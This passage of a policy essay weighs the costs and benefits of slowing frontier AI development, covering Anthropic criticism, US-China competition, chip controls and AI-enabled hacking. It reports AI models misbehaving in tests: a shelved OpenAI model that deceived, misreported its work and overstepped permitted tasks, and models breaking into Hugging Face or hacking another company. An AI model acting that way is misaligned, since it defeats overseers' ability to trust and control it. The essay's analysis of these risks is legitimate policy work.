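This is the complaint behind *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised and published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, yet "races to build it ...". They also say the company has quietly weakened its safety pledges and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

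Anthropic's share prospectus supports part of the charge. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that by November the company was telling investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and presenting it as a possible competitive advantage. Anthropic had warned about the same loop in June.

Amodei can fairly answer the suggestion that Anthropic's caution is only talk by pointing to decisions that hurt the company commercially. Those he had earlier listed for Calvin include delaying Mythos, filtering out biology content very aggressively, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees that these decisions came at substantial cost.

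The statement also leaves open the main question of whether Anthropic should slow down. Its signatories include Nate Soares, who wants a global ban, and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster progress. They could agree that Anthropic shouldn't call itself safe and still disagree about whether it should slow down. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, their criticism of its motives would mostly no longer apply, but its rivals would still be racing.

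Some evidence suggests that the leading companies differ less than their staff believe. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic found that Claude had done something similar, and Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company during a security evaluation (MacRumors, 2026). The companies' testing had failed in much the same way, though they didn't all respond alike.

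If the gap between first and second place is small, the leader risks little by pausing briefly. A longer pause would give companies further back time to catch up, and some of them may be much less careful. The nearest rival's carefulness matters most for a pause of a few weeks, but a company pausing for a year would have to consider everyone who could catch up in that time.

### The model OpenAI shelved

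OpenAI provided a small test of the argument on 28 September 2026, when it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October as an improvement on GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched at the start of September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

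Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had become less "lazy", meaning that it gave up less often when a task got hard. Perhaps the same persistence made it more likely to overstep its instructions. If so, OpenAI couldn't remove the fault without losing some of what made the model useful.

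The delay was short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to launch it. OpenAI might have released GPT-6.2 in November anyway, in which case customers missed one version but got the next on time. The ten-week gap between flagship models was still noticeable for a company that had been releasing models at what *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) calls "breakneck speed".

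OpenAI's position slipped in the meantime. It had claimed first place in September. By late October, Mowshowitz was discussing two new rivals in *AI #191*: Muse Wonder, which he thought people had oversold, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Artificial Analysis then ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second behind it.

It is hard to know how much of this resulted from shelving the release. Fable 5.2 might have beaten GPT-6.1 as well, so OpenAI may have lost only a few more weeks in the lead. OpenAI's separate pause in training that September could also have slowed GPT-6.2.

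A company can also gain by being cautious. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, cites experts who say that warnings and calls for safeguards may help AI companies win political influence and attract investors. Anthropic's experience in the spring fits this. In April it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 40 organisations. According to Fudan University, it raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, overtaking OpenAI. Investors had many other reasons to buy, but the restriction evidently didn't deter them.

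The case is decent evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that any company that delays alone will be ruined. OpenAI withheld a flagship model and was still in second place seven weeks later. The lead went to Anthropic, which has its own safety staff and has delayed its own models, rather than to a careless newcomer.

It is much weaker evidence about the effect of stopping work on AI. A company that cancels a release can still use the model internally and train the next one, so it loses sales but not necessarily much research. Rai reports that Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Measuring the effect of a halt in research would require a leading company to stop training for several months while its rivals carried on, and none has tried that.

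A company that lost a few weeks in the autumn of 2026 also lost fairly little compared with what it could lose later. After METR's November assessment, Kokotajlo's baseline scenario became an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #194*. Mowshowitz himself thinks many people have now moved their forecasts too far. If rivals were improving their models ten times as fast as today, a company that stopped for six weeks would fall behind by more than a year of progress at today's pace.

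## Estimating what rival states gain

If their government allowed it, American AI companies could slow down together so that none overtook the others, but Chinese companies would still be free to continue. President Trump gives this as his reason for refusing a slowdown. Dario Amodei wants a slowdown, but he partly accepts the argument and limits his own proposal because of it.

### Amodei's proposal

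Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Two things convinced him: the faster progress since about the summer, as AI began helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. His plan, published in September, has three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order:

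1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has promised to do this whatever its competitors do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for some of this, because the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate.
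3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

Amodei doesn't want companies to stop training models. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes that spending "even an extra year or two" on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

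Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as writing that the slowdown among democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If democracies slow by more than that, he expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead, so he wants the lead to be "as large as possible". According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he would refuse to sell China advanced AI chips, crack down on smuggling, and stop Chinese companies from training on the output of American models.

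Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, along with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The plan includes his proposed wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days between models.

An extra year or two is longer than most estimates of the American lead, which are closer to seven months. So the slowdown Amodei wants may exceed the limit he sets, unless China also slows down.

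### The case against giving China time

Trump holds that the United States is ahead in AI and must not lose its lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." On this view, a slowdown would give China time to catch up without requiring anything from it in return. The argument assumes only that a lost lead would be very hard to win back, so it applies even if Chinese companies are neither reckless nor close behind.

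Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who advises Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic can afford compliance staff and evaluators more easily than a small competitor can. Mandatory tests could also keep American models waiting for approval while Chinese developers released theirs.

Some people in the industry expect China to catch up soon even without a slowdown. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that in June Elon Musk predicted that China would match Anthropic's Fable by early 2027. Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu), replied that it "won't take that long".

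Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The plan asks China to cooperate while calling for stronger measures to keep it behind, so Beijing's rejection is understandable. The two governments have agreed on something smaller, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House took steps to set up during Xi Jinping's state visit in September.

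### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that American companies have built every leading model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

These figures rely on release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is the most careful attempt to estimate how a slowdown would affect the gap. It adds two months because American companies often hold their best models back longer before release. An average since 2023 may also understate the current gap, which is growing if AI has recently started to speed up research at Anthropic and OpenAI more than at Chinese companies.

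How long China would take to make the same progress without American help is a separate question. One kind of help is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese developers can also wait for training data to get cheaper, read American research, or steal a model. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. That should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months, but distillation cuts that lead by about half. ChinaTalk suspects that all the kinds of copying together cut it by somewhat more.

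Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, shows how far the country trails the United States in hardware. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has roughly 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's directory entry, *Huawei Horinger*, estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, and that it will reach 141,000 in early 2028.

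Huawei can't easily make up the difference by building more chips. They need a special fast memory that China struggles to produce, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of it as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia's chips will also do about nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's by then, up from nearly three times. Multiplying the two gaps gives Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2028, compared with about 200 times in 2026. China is catching up in chip production, but too slowly to matter during a slowdown of a year or two.

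Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, thinks that many people in Washington worry about the wrong things. They point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but China lacks the advanced chips to use that power for AI. They also mention famous researchers who have gone home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough for a slowdown, nobody had a clear answer. This is a good objection to anyone who says that America must first get further ahead, since that condition can never be met unless they specify how large the lead must be.

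### How fast a slowdown uses up the lead

Suppose the United States leads China by seven months of progress at their current pace, then halves its own pace while China keeps going at the same speed. The lead shrinks by half a month each month and is gone after 14 months. In that time the United States makes the progress it would otherwise have made in seven months, so it gains seven extra months for safety work.

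Slowing more gently doesn't change that total. If America slows to three-quarters of its old pace, its lead lasts 28 months, but it makes 21 months of progress in that time and so gains only seven months. If the follower keeps its pace, a slowdown can gain only as much time as the leader is ahead.

But China's pace depends partly on having something to copy. Suppose China would be 14 months behind without copying, and that copying closes half the gap. This gives the same seven-month gap at the start. If America halves its pace, China's own work is only seven months behind after 14 months, and copying reduces that to three and a half. The two countries draw level after 28 months, and by then America has gained 14 extra months.

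| Months since the slowdown began | American progress | American lead if China keeps its pace | American lead if copying slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 months | 7 months |
| 7 | 3.5 months | 3.5 months | 5.25 months |
| 14 | 7 months | none | 3.5 months |
| 28 | 14 months | China leads by 7 months | none |

In the second case, the time gained equals the lead that China would have to close by itself, so estimates of how much China copies matter a great deal. A seven-month slowdown would fall short of what Amodei wants, but 14 months would be just about enough.

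America would probably want to keep some of its lead in reserve. If it keeps three months, the slowdown gains four months if China maintains its pace, or eight if copying slows. Stopping all copying would increase the gain from eight months to eleven. If America kept no lead in reserve, stopping all copying would make no difference, because China would have nothing left to copy once it caught up.

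The same measure applies to Amodei's wait. If all progress stopped during each wait, a seven-month lead would cover two waits of 90 days or three of 60. A fourteen-month lead would cover four of 90 days or seven of 60. Companies would presumably continue some research while they waited, so each wait would reduce the lead by less than its full length.

The second example may be too optimistic about copying, because it assumes that what China copies won't help its later work. A good coding model helps its developer build the next model, even if it was copied. ChinaTalk thinks China copies most in coding, where companies find copying hard to prevent. They can hide a model's reasoning, but a customer who uses the model to write software still sees the files it edits and the tests it runs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%,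 but it expects copiers to find ways around them.

Theft would be worse, because if China stole the best American model during a slowdown, America would immediately lose its lead and would have gained only the time before the theft.

### Slowing research or delaying release

Companies could also keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each new model. ChinaTalk supposes that copying is worth six months of progress to China. If American companies kept their models private for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh material to copy, and the real gap between American and Chinese models would stay much the same or grow.

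This answers the worry about testing queues fairly well, at least for China. But longer testing wouldn't slow AI development. Capability would rise just as fast inside the company, and a model could escape from a test or help build its successor before anyone released it. Longer testing therefore reduces the risks from released models more than the risks from developing them.

A different reply comes from Scott Alexander, who argues that safety rules would cost little of the American lead. The computing figures support him. If 16 times as much computing power is worth 13 months, and each doubling is worth the same amount of time, then the lead is:

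lead in months = 13 × ln(American advantage)/ln(16)

Suppose safety rules use up 2% of the American companies' computing power (an invented figure). Their computing advantage would fall from 16 times to 15.7 times, and their lead would shrink by about three days. If they gave up half their computing power, their advantage would fall to eight times, and their lead would shrink by a little over three months.

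But by the same formula, such measures gain little time. Giving up half the computing power shortens America's lead by three months because it delays American AI by three months. Alexander's reply is therefore a strong defence of testing and reporting rules, whose value lies in what the tests find, but it does not justify a slowdown that lasts for years, which would use up far more of the lead.

### Whether chip controls can buy more time

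Until recently, Chinese companies could use chips they weren't allowed to import by renting them abroad, mostly in Malaysia. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. As ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains, anyone who supplies chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than a small cluster's worth, about 760 H100s.

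Rented chips make up about a fifth of China's computing power and a third of what it can use to train leading models. ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10% of this rented power the rule blocks, China's computing power for such training will be delayed by just over a month by the end of 2028. Blocking half of it would cause a delay of nearly six months.

US curbs on overseas computing could slow some Chinese AI companies substantially. If Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, lost all its overseas computing power, it could go from a major release roughly every six months to one every year or more, according to a person familiar with its operations cited in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). (VOA writes "SI", for superintelligence, instead of AI.) Zhipu's next model, which was due in November, may slip into 2027. If every Chinese developer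 slowed by half, America could halve its own pace without losing any of its lead.

That is unlikely. Mint reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, although Tencent's president has said that training its models will take longer. A company that releases half as often may also make bigger improvements each time. A more modest guess is that the rule sets China's own work back another six months. In the copying example, China would then be 20 months behind on its own work and ten months behind with copying, and a slowdown could give America 20 months instead of 14.

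Even this requires the government to enforce the rule, which ChinaTalk doubts it will do. Smugglers already get chips through some of the same channels, and the rule exempts computing that companies use only to recommend things such as videos. A delay in computing power also tends to be longer than the resulting delay in capability, because copying makes up some of the difference. A delay that builds up by the end of 2028 would come too late if an intelligence explosion began in 2027.

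China could also retaliate against attempts to hold it back. It supplies rare earths that America needs for missiles and drones, and many of the components in American data centres. NDTV describes this as the main difficulty in holding China back. Trump has been open to selling China some fairly advanced Nvidia chips. His administration can hardly argue that America has no time to spare for safety while it sells China the means to catch up, though it could reply that it still withholds the best chips.

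### What the lead is worth

Everything so far assumes that it matters who reaches superintelligence first. Amodei gives two reasons why it does, in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). The first is that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies try to avoid. The second is that if they got through those risks safely, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

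Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories and engineers to produce drones, and an army that knows how to use them. A few months' lead in test scores might make no difference to a war.

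This is convincing about today's models but less so about superintelligence, which could design weapons and run factories far better than people do, and which might make a few months very valuable. Bauschard replies that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else that makes a country strong, nobody should assume that the country's government will still control it. He accuses Amodei of forgetting this when discussing China. That seems a little unfair, since Amodei's first reason is that Chinese AI might be misaligned. But Bauschard's point does weaken Amodei's second reason, military domination by China, because it requires the Chinese government to have solved the problem that Amodei thinks America needs an extra year or two to solve.

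The value of the lead can be measured in the same points as the other harms. If a reader thinks a Chinese victory would certainly lead to Chinese domination of the world, and that this would be a third as bad as catastrophe, they would count a Chinese victory as 33 points worse than an American one. If the chance of domination were one in four, the difference would be about 8 points. Any extra risk of misalignment would add to this difference.

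In the next example, racing ahead carries a 20% risk. Using up the whole lead turns a certain American victory into an even race, so the slowdown adds a 50% chance of a Chinese victory. The table shows how much worse that victory could be before the slowdown did more harm than good, after subtracting 0.76 points a year for the lives lost to delay.

| | Safety progress of 50% a year | Safety progress of 10% a year |
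|---|---|---|
| China keeps its pace (7 months gained) | 12 points | 1.5 points |
| Copying slows (14 months gained) | 20 points | 3 points |

If safety work goes slowly, even a mild preference for an American victory rules out using up the whole lead. If it goes quickly, the decision depends on the answers to Bauschard's questions. The reader who counted 8 points should accept the slowdown in both examples, while the one who counted 33 should refuse it in both. Keeping part of the lead would make the slowdown easier to accept, because the United States would still be ahead.

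A very large lead has its own dangers. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late. Nobody can reliably estimate this risk, but it counts against Amodei's view that the lead should be as large as possible, and in favour of slowing down together.

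### Getting both countries to slow

Richard Ngo, in *Selective Optimism*, raises the possibility that fears at home will restrain both governments. There is some sign of this in Washington. Trump rejected the slowdown, but a White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended industry-wide steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. China has in effect blocked imports of the Nvidia chips that Trump was willing to sell, so that its companies will use Chinese ones. Its motive is self-reliance rather than safety, but the block shows that Beijing will accept slower progress in AI for something it cares about more.

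Neither example amounts to a slowdown, and a government that holds back for its own reasons can change its mind without telling anyone. A formal agreement would be more reliable, but the terms would have to suit both sides. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that America should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. The first claim is a problem for Amodei's plan, which keeps chip export controls in place while seeking cooperation. Plan A avoids the problem by giving both countries the same ceiling on capability and letting whichever is behind catch up.

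Under Plan A, China can't use an American slowdown to get ahead unless it cheats, so the objection depends on whether inspection can catch cheating. The plan relies on limiting computing power because chips are much easier to track than ideas. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI worked out Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images of its buildings and cooling equipment, without anyone's permission. But satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model, so the plan needs inspectors on site.

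If ChinaTalk is right that the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s is a third of what China can use to train leading models, the total is about 3.6 million. Plan A expects inspectors to miss 1.5% of existing chips, which would be the equivalent of about 54,000 H100s, or two-thirds of a Horinger. Both the total and the number missed would be larger by the time anyone signed a deal.

A secret project of that size would be tiny compared with the legal ones, but it could start from a copy of the best legal model, and during the years at the ceiling it would be the only one trying to go further. Kokotajlo's objection to Plan S, that a secret project would overtake everyone else, therefore applies to his own plan too during those years. Plan A adds some chance of catching the cheat first, through its inspectors and joint control of new chips. If these measures would probably succeed, there is little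 reason to fear that China would gain from the slowdown, but if they would fail, the earlier calculation in which China keeps its pace applies.

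## Estimating misuse of human-level AI during a slowdown

Even if nobody cheated on a slowdown, criminals, terrorists and hostile states could still misuse existing AI. In the running example, 4 points covered cheating and misuse together, with no breakdown between them.

Bostrom includes misuse in his list of ways a pause could backfire. The argument runs as follows:

1. Human-level AI is dangerous in hostile hands, because it gives people expert help that they could never have hired.
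2. A slowdown lengthens the time the world has to live with such AI.
3. More capable AI could have supplied defences, such as software with far fewer flaws or faster vaccines against engineered diseases.
4. A slowdown therefore leaves people in danger for longer than necessary.

Few people would deny that human-level AI can do harm or that a slowdown prolongs the period in which it is the best AI available. But attackers could use stronger AI too, so the argument works only if stronger AI would improve defences enough to prevent more misuse than it enabled.

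### The attacks of autumn 2026

The best evidence on misuse comes from hacking. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, some of the attackers got into organisations' systems and disrupted their work. They were finding old weaknesses within minutes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years, rather than exploiting new kinds of flaw. CyberScoop reported that the NCSC believed good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

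The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, similarly concluded on 30 November that AI tools let attackers work at "greater speed and scale" without changing their methods or the weaknesses they target, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. On 5 December the FBI warned that criminals were using AI to carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. The criminals had hit government agencies, police and critical infrastructure since October, according to Report's *FBI warns hackers increasingly use AI to target governments and companies* (2026).

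The sharpest rise is in Japan, where companies reported 303 breaches of personal data in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*. The daily rate was about five times higher in October. *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com, attributes many of the year's breaches to AI tools but gives no count. It also points out that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies, so there may have been fewer than 830 attacks.

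These attacks show that people will misuse AI once it is cheap and easy to use, but they are weak evidence that the world needs stronger AI to protect itself. If ordinary security would stop nearly all of them, the victims mostly lacked the money, staff or will to set it up. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, believes that the tools to protect the UK from AI-powered attacks already exist and that only the urgency is new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Cheap AI could do the security work for small firms that can't afford specialists, but human-level AI could do that during a slowdown.

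### What stronger models add to attacks

Future attacks may be harder to stop. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberate way in, then told several models to take control of part of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but September's GPT-6 Astra and November's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

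GPT-6.2 Astra, which came about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, cut the cost of a typical successful attack by 61%, from $429 to $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The test was easier for the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Haigh cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Still, the change from one model to the next is important for judging a slowdown, because if every developer had stopped improving its models in the summer of 2026, neither attackers nor defenders would have gained this ability.

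### What stronger models add to defence

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April so that selected organisations could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Mozilla used it to find 271 security flaws in its Firefox browser, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had found 22 in a slightly older version. Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, wrote that defenders finally had a chance to win decisively. The NCSC has had similar results on a smaller scale, using frontier AI in a pilot project to find hundreds of possible flaws in government code, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

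Mozilla's result is good evidence that stronger AI helps defenders. But a flaw that only a stronger model can find is dangerous mainly if an attacker has such a model. If everyone's AI had stopped at the level of Opus 4.6, most of those 271 flaws would have stayed in Firefox, and attackers would have struggled to find them too.

A slowdown would also give defenders time to catch up. Suppose an organisation needs six months to repair the weaknesses that a new model exposes. If a stronger model comes out every ten weeks, two more arrive before the organisation has finished those repairs. If models stop improving, it can finish them. A stronger model might speed up the repairs, but it can't always replace an old system that the organisation needs to keep running.

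Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, predicted in October 2025 that many organisations would go through "quite a painful correction" because they couldn't use AI to defend themselves. He expected the country to end up far safer afterwards, according to The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*. During a slowdown, those organisations could adjust while attackers' tools improved more slowly. The tools would still improve, because AISI found that bigger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could make the same model more effective.

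Defences may take longer to deploy against biological attacks than against cyberattacks, because a software company can send out a fix overnight, while a new vaccine takes months to test, make and distribute. An attack with an engineered disease could therefore do enormous damage even if researchers found a defence quickly, and more advanced AI might shorten that delay.

It is less clear how much AI would help someone carry out such an attack. In 2024, AISI found that some models could answer questions on biology and chemistry about as well as people with PhDs, according to The Independent. But a test of knowledge may overstate how much the models would help a beginner, who also needs materials and practical laboratory skills. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, treats the danger from AI hacking as already here and thinks biological risks "may soon follow". Estimates for biology are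 therefore much less certain than estimates for hacking.

### Nielsen's objection

In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) of the Astera Institute rejects the idea that superintelligence would make the world safer from misuse. He thinks the main danger of superintelligence is the power it gives its users, and that this danger would remain even if people kept control of it.

Nielsen's argument starts from the possibility that there is a "recipe for ruin", meaning a cheap technology that almost anyone could make and that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one today. If one exists, superintelligence might find it within years instead of centuries, because the understanding of nature that leads to cures also leads to weapons. Nielsen doesn't think alignment would prevent this. A company could train its AI to refuse dangerous requests, but armies and others who didn't want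 those limits would build AI without them.

Nielsen accepts that people usually cope with new technology by fixing problems as they arise, and he expects this to work well for AI in the short term. He also considers the reply that superintelligence could help with defence. He answers that institutions may not adapt in time, and that some weapons are much easier to make than to stop. Scientists did act in time on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal molecules. Those who had been working towards them publicly gave up the research after concluding that the organisms might cause mass extinctions. They had time to notice the danger, but human researchers might have less if AI were doing the research much faster.

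Nielsen offers his scenarios as illustrations and doesn't show that a recipe for ruin exists. Some of his evidence also counts against spending a long time at human level. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the end of the world. It had more than 10,000 recruits, including some trained scientists, and it killed dozens of people, far fewer than it hoped to. Expert-level AI might have supplied the skills the cult lacked, even without being superintelligent.

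Nielsen's argument also affects how people should use a slowdown. If developers spent the whole time on alignment, they might end up with obedient AI but a world no better protected against the people giving it orders. Nielsen would put more effort into building defences and strengthening institutions outside the AI companies. A slowdown could allow time for both this work and alignment.

A single careful organisation that controlled the only superintelligence might be able to protect everybody. But Nielsen expects others to build their own unless that organisation comes to dominate the world. So superintelligence would most plausibly supply the defences if one group had a monopoly on it, and Kokotajlo's group fears that such a monopoly could produce a dictator.

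### Open models and restricted access

Attackers can get around a company's safeguards by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that the best of these were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. Nielsen cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt in which a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking dangerous biological agents.

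Sources disagree about which models criminals use most. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, published in September, found that most documented criminal activity involved closed models. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that in November the FBI examined attackers' installations of one popular hacking tool and found mostly Chinese models, which were cheap and had no obvious safeguards against this use.

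Both could be right, because companies that run closed models can monitor their customers and publish what they catch, while private use of open models leaves no such record. The FBI's evidence is also more recent. Attackers can also get around the controls on closed models. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell versions with the safeguards disabled, and O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC found attackers using illegal resellers of access to AI models.

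Restricted access can still give defenders a head start. In November Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If open models stay four to seven months behind at hacking, attackers will get one that matches Fable 5.2, without its safeguards, between March and June 2027.

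That may be enough time for a company like Mozilla to repair its software, but probably not for a hospital that depends on old equipment. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* reports that the NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI defence, while those with old technology fall behind and become more attractive targets.

A slowdown that applied only to the leading companies would eventually erase this head start. Open models would keep improving, though more slowly without new American models to copy, until they matched the best closed ones. Attackers and defenders would then have equally good AI, whereas continued progress would have kept defenders a few months ahead. This objection is strong against a slowdown that leaves out open models, but much weaker against one that covers every developer, because attackers' models would stop improving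 too.

Amodei proposes having independent evaluators test the most powerful models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and letting the government block a release. Such a law couldn't bind developers abroad or recall models that people have already downloaded. Plan A covers both countries and relies on its control of chips, but it would have companies publish training methods that could help someone build a dangerous model.

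### How much risk a slowdown adds

If the invented 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe from existing AI used earlier comes entirely from misuse, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is 1 − 0.995^T. This is 1.0% over two years, 2.5% over five and 4.9% over ten.

Only the part that stronger AI would have prevented counts against the slowdown. If h is the yearly risk during the slowdown, and stronger AI would have multiplied that risk by k, the slowdown adds:

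(1 − kh)^T − (1 − h)^T

For small risks, this is close to (1 − k) × h × T. The table gives the result in percentage points when h is 0.5%. A negative number means the slowdown reduces the risk of misuse.

| What stronger AI would do to the yearly risk | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Halve it | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Leave it unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
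| Double it | −1.0 | −2.4 | −4.7 |

If stronger AI would halve the risk of misuse, misuse accounts for 1.2 of the 4 points that the running example allowed for cheating and misuse, which leaves 2.8 for cheating. The total downside stays at 9 points, and the slowdown is worthwhile if the risk of racing ahead, excluding misuse, is above 18%. If stronger AI would eliminate the risk of misuse, that threshold rises to 21%. If it would double the risk of misuse, as it might on Nielsen's argument, the threshold falls to 11%. This range is twice as wide as the range from different assumptions about medicine and growth during the slowdown.

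Short pauses add very little misuse risk. At 0.5% a year, a six-week delay adds at most 0.06 percentage points, and Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days adds at most 0.08 to 0.12. Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years, but AI would be below human level for the first few years, so the last column of the table probably overstates the plan's effect.

The yearly risk might also change during a long slowdown. If defenders caught up and the risk fell by a fifth each year, the total over ten years would be 2.2% instead of 4.9%. If it rose by a fifth each year, because more people got hold of the models and learned to use them, the total would be about 12%. A government could therefore agree to a long slowdown but end it early if serious attacks became more common and stronger AI looked likely to stop them.

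Most misuse would fall far short of a catastrophe. If we count only existing lives, an attack that killed 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, would be a hundredth as bad as extinction. A 1% yearly chance of such an attack would add the equivalent of only 0.05 percentage points of extinction risk over five years, even if stronger AI would have prevented every such attack. The figure would be higher if the attack could set off a major war, which Nielsen considers a real danger. Data breaches like Japan's add almost nothing to this estimate, although they harm the people affected.

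### Bostrom's doubled death rate

Bostrom supposes that the annual death rate doubles once AGI exists, from one in forty to one in twenty, and that a successful superintelligence would bring it down again. The doubling would add about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times as many as now occur from all causes. It makes the best pause shorter, but he calls the effect "fairly modest".

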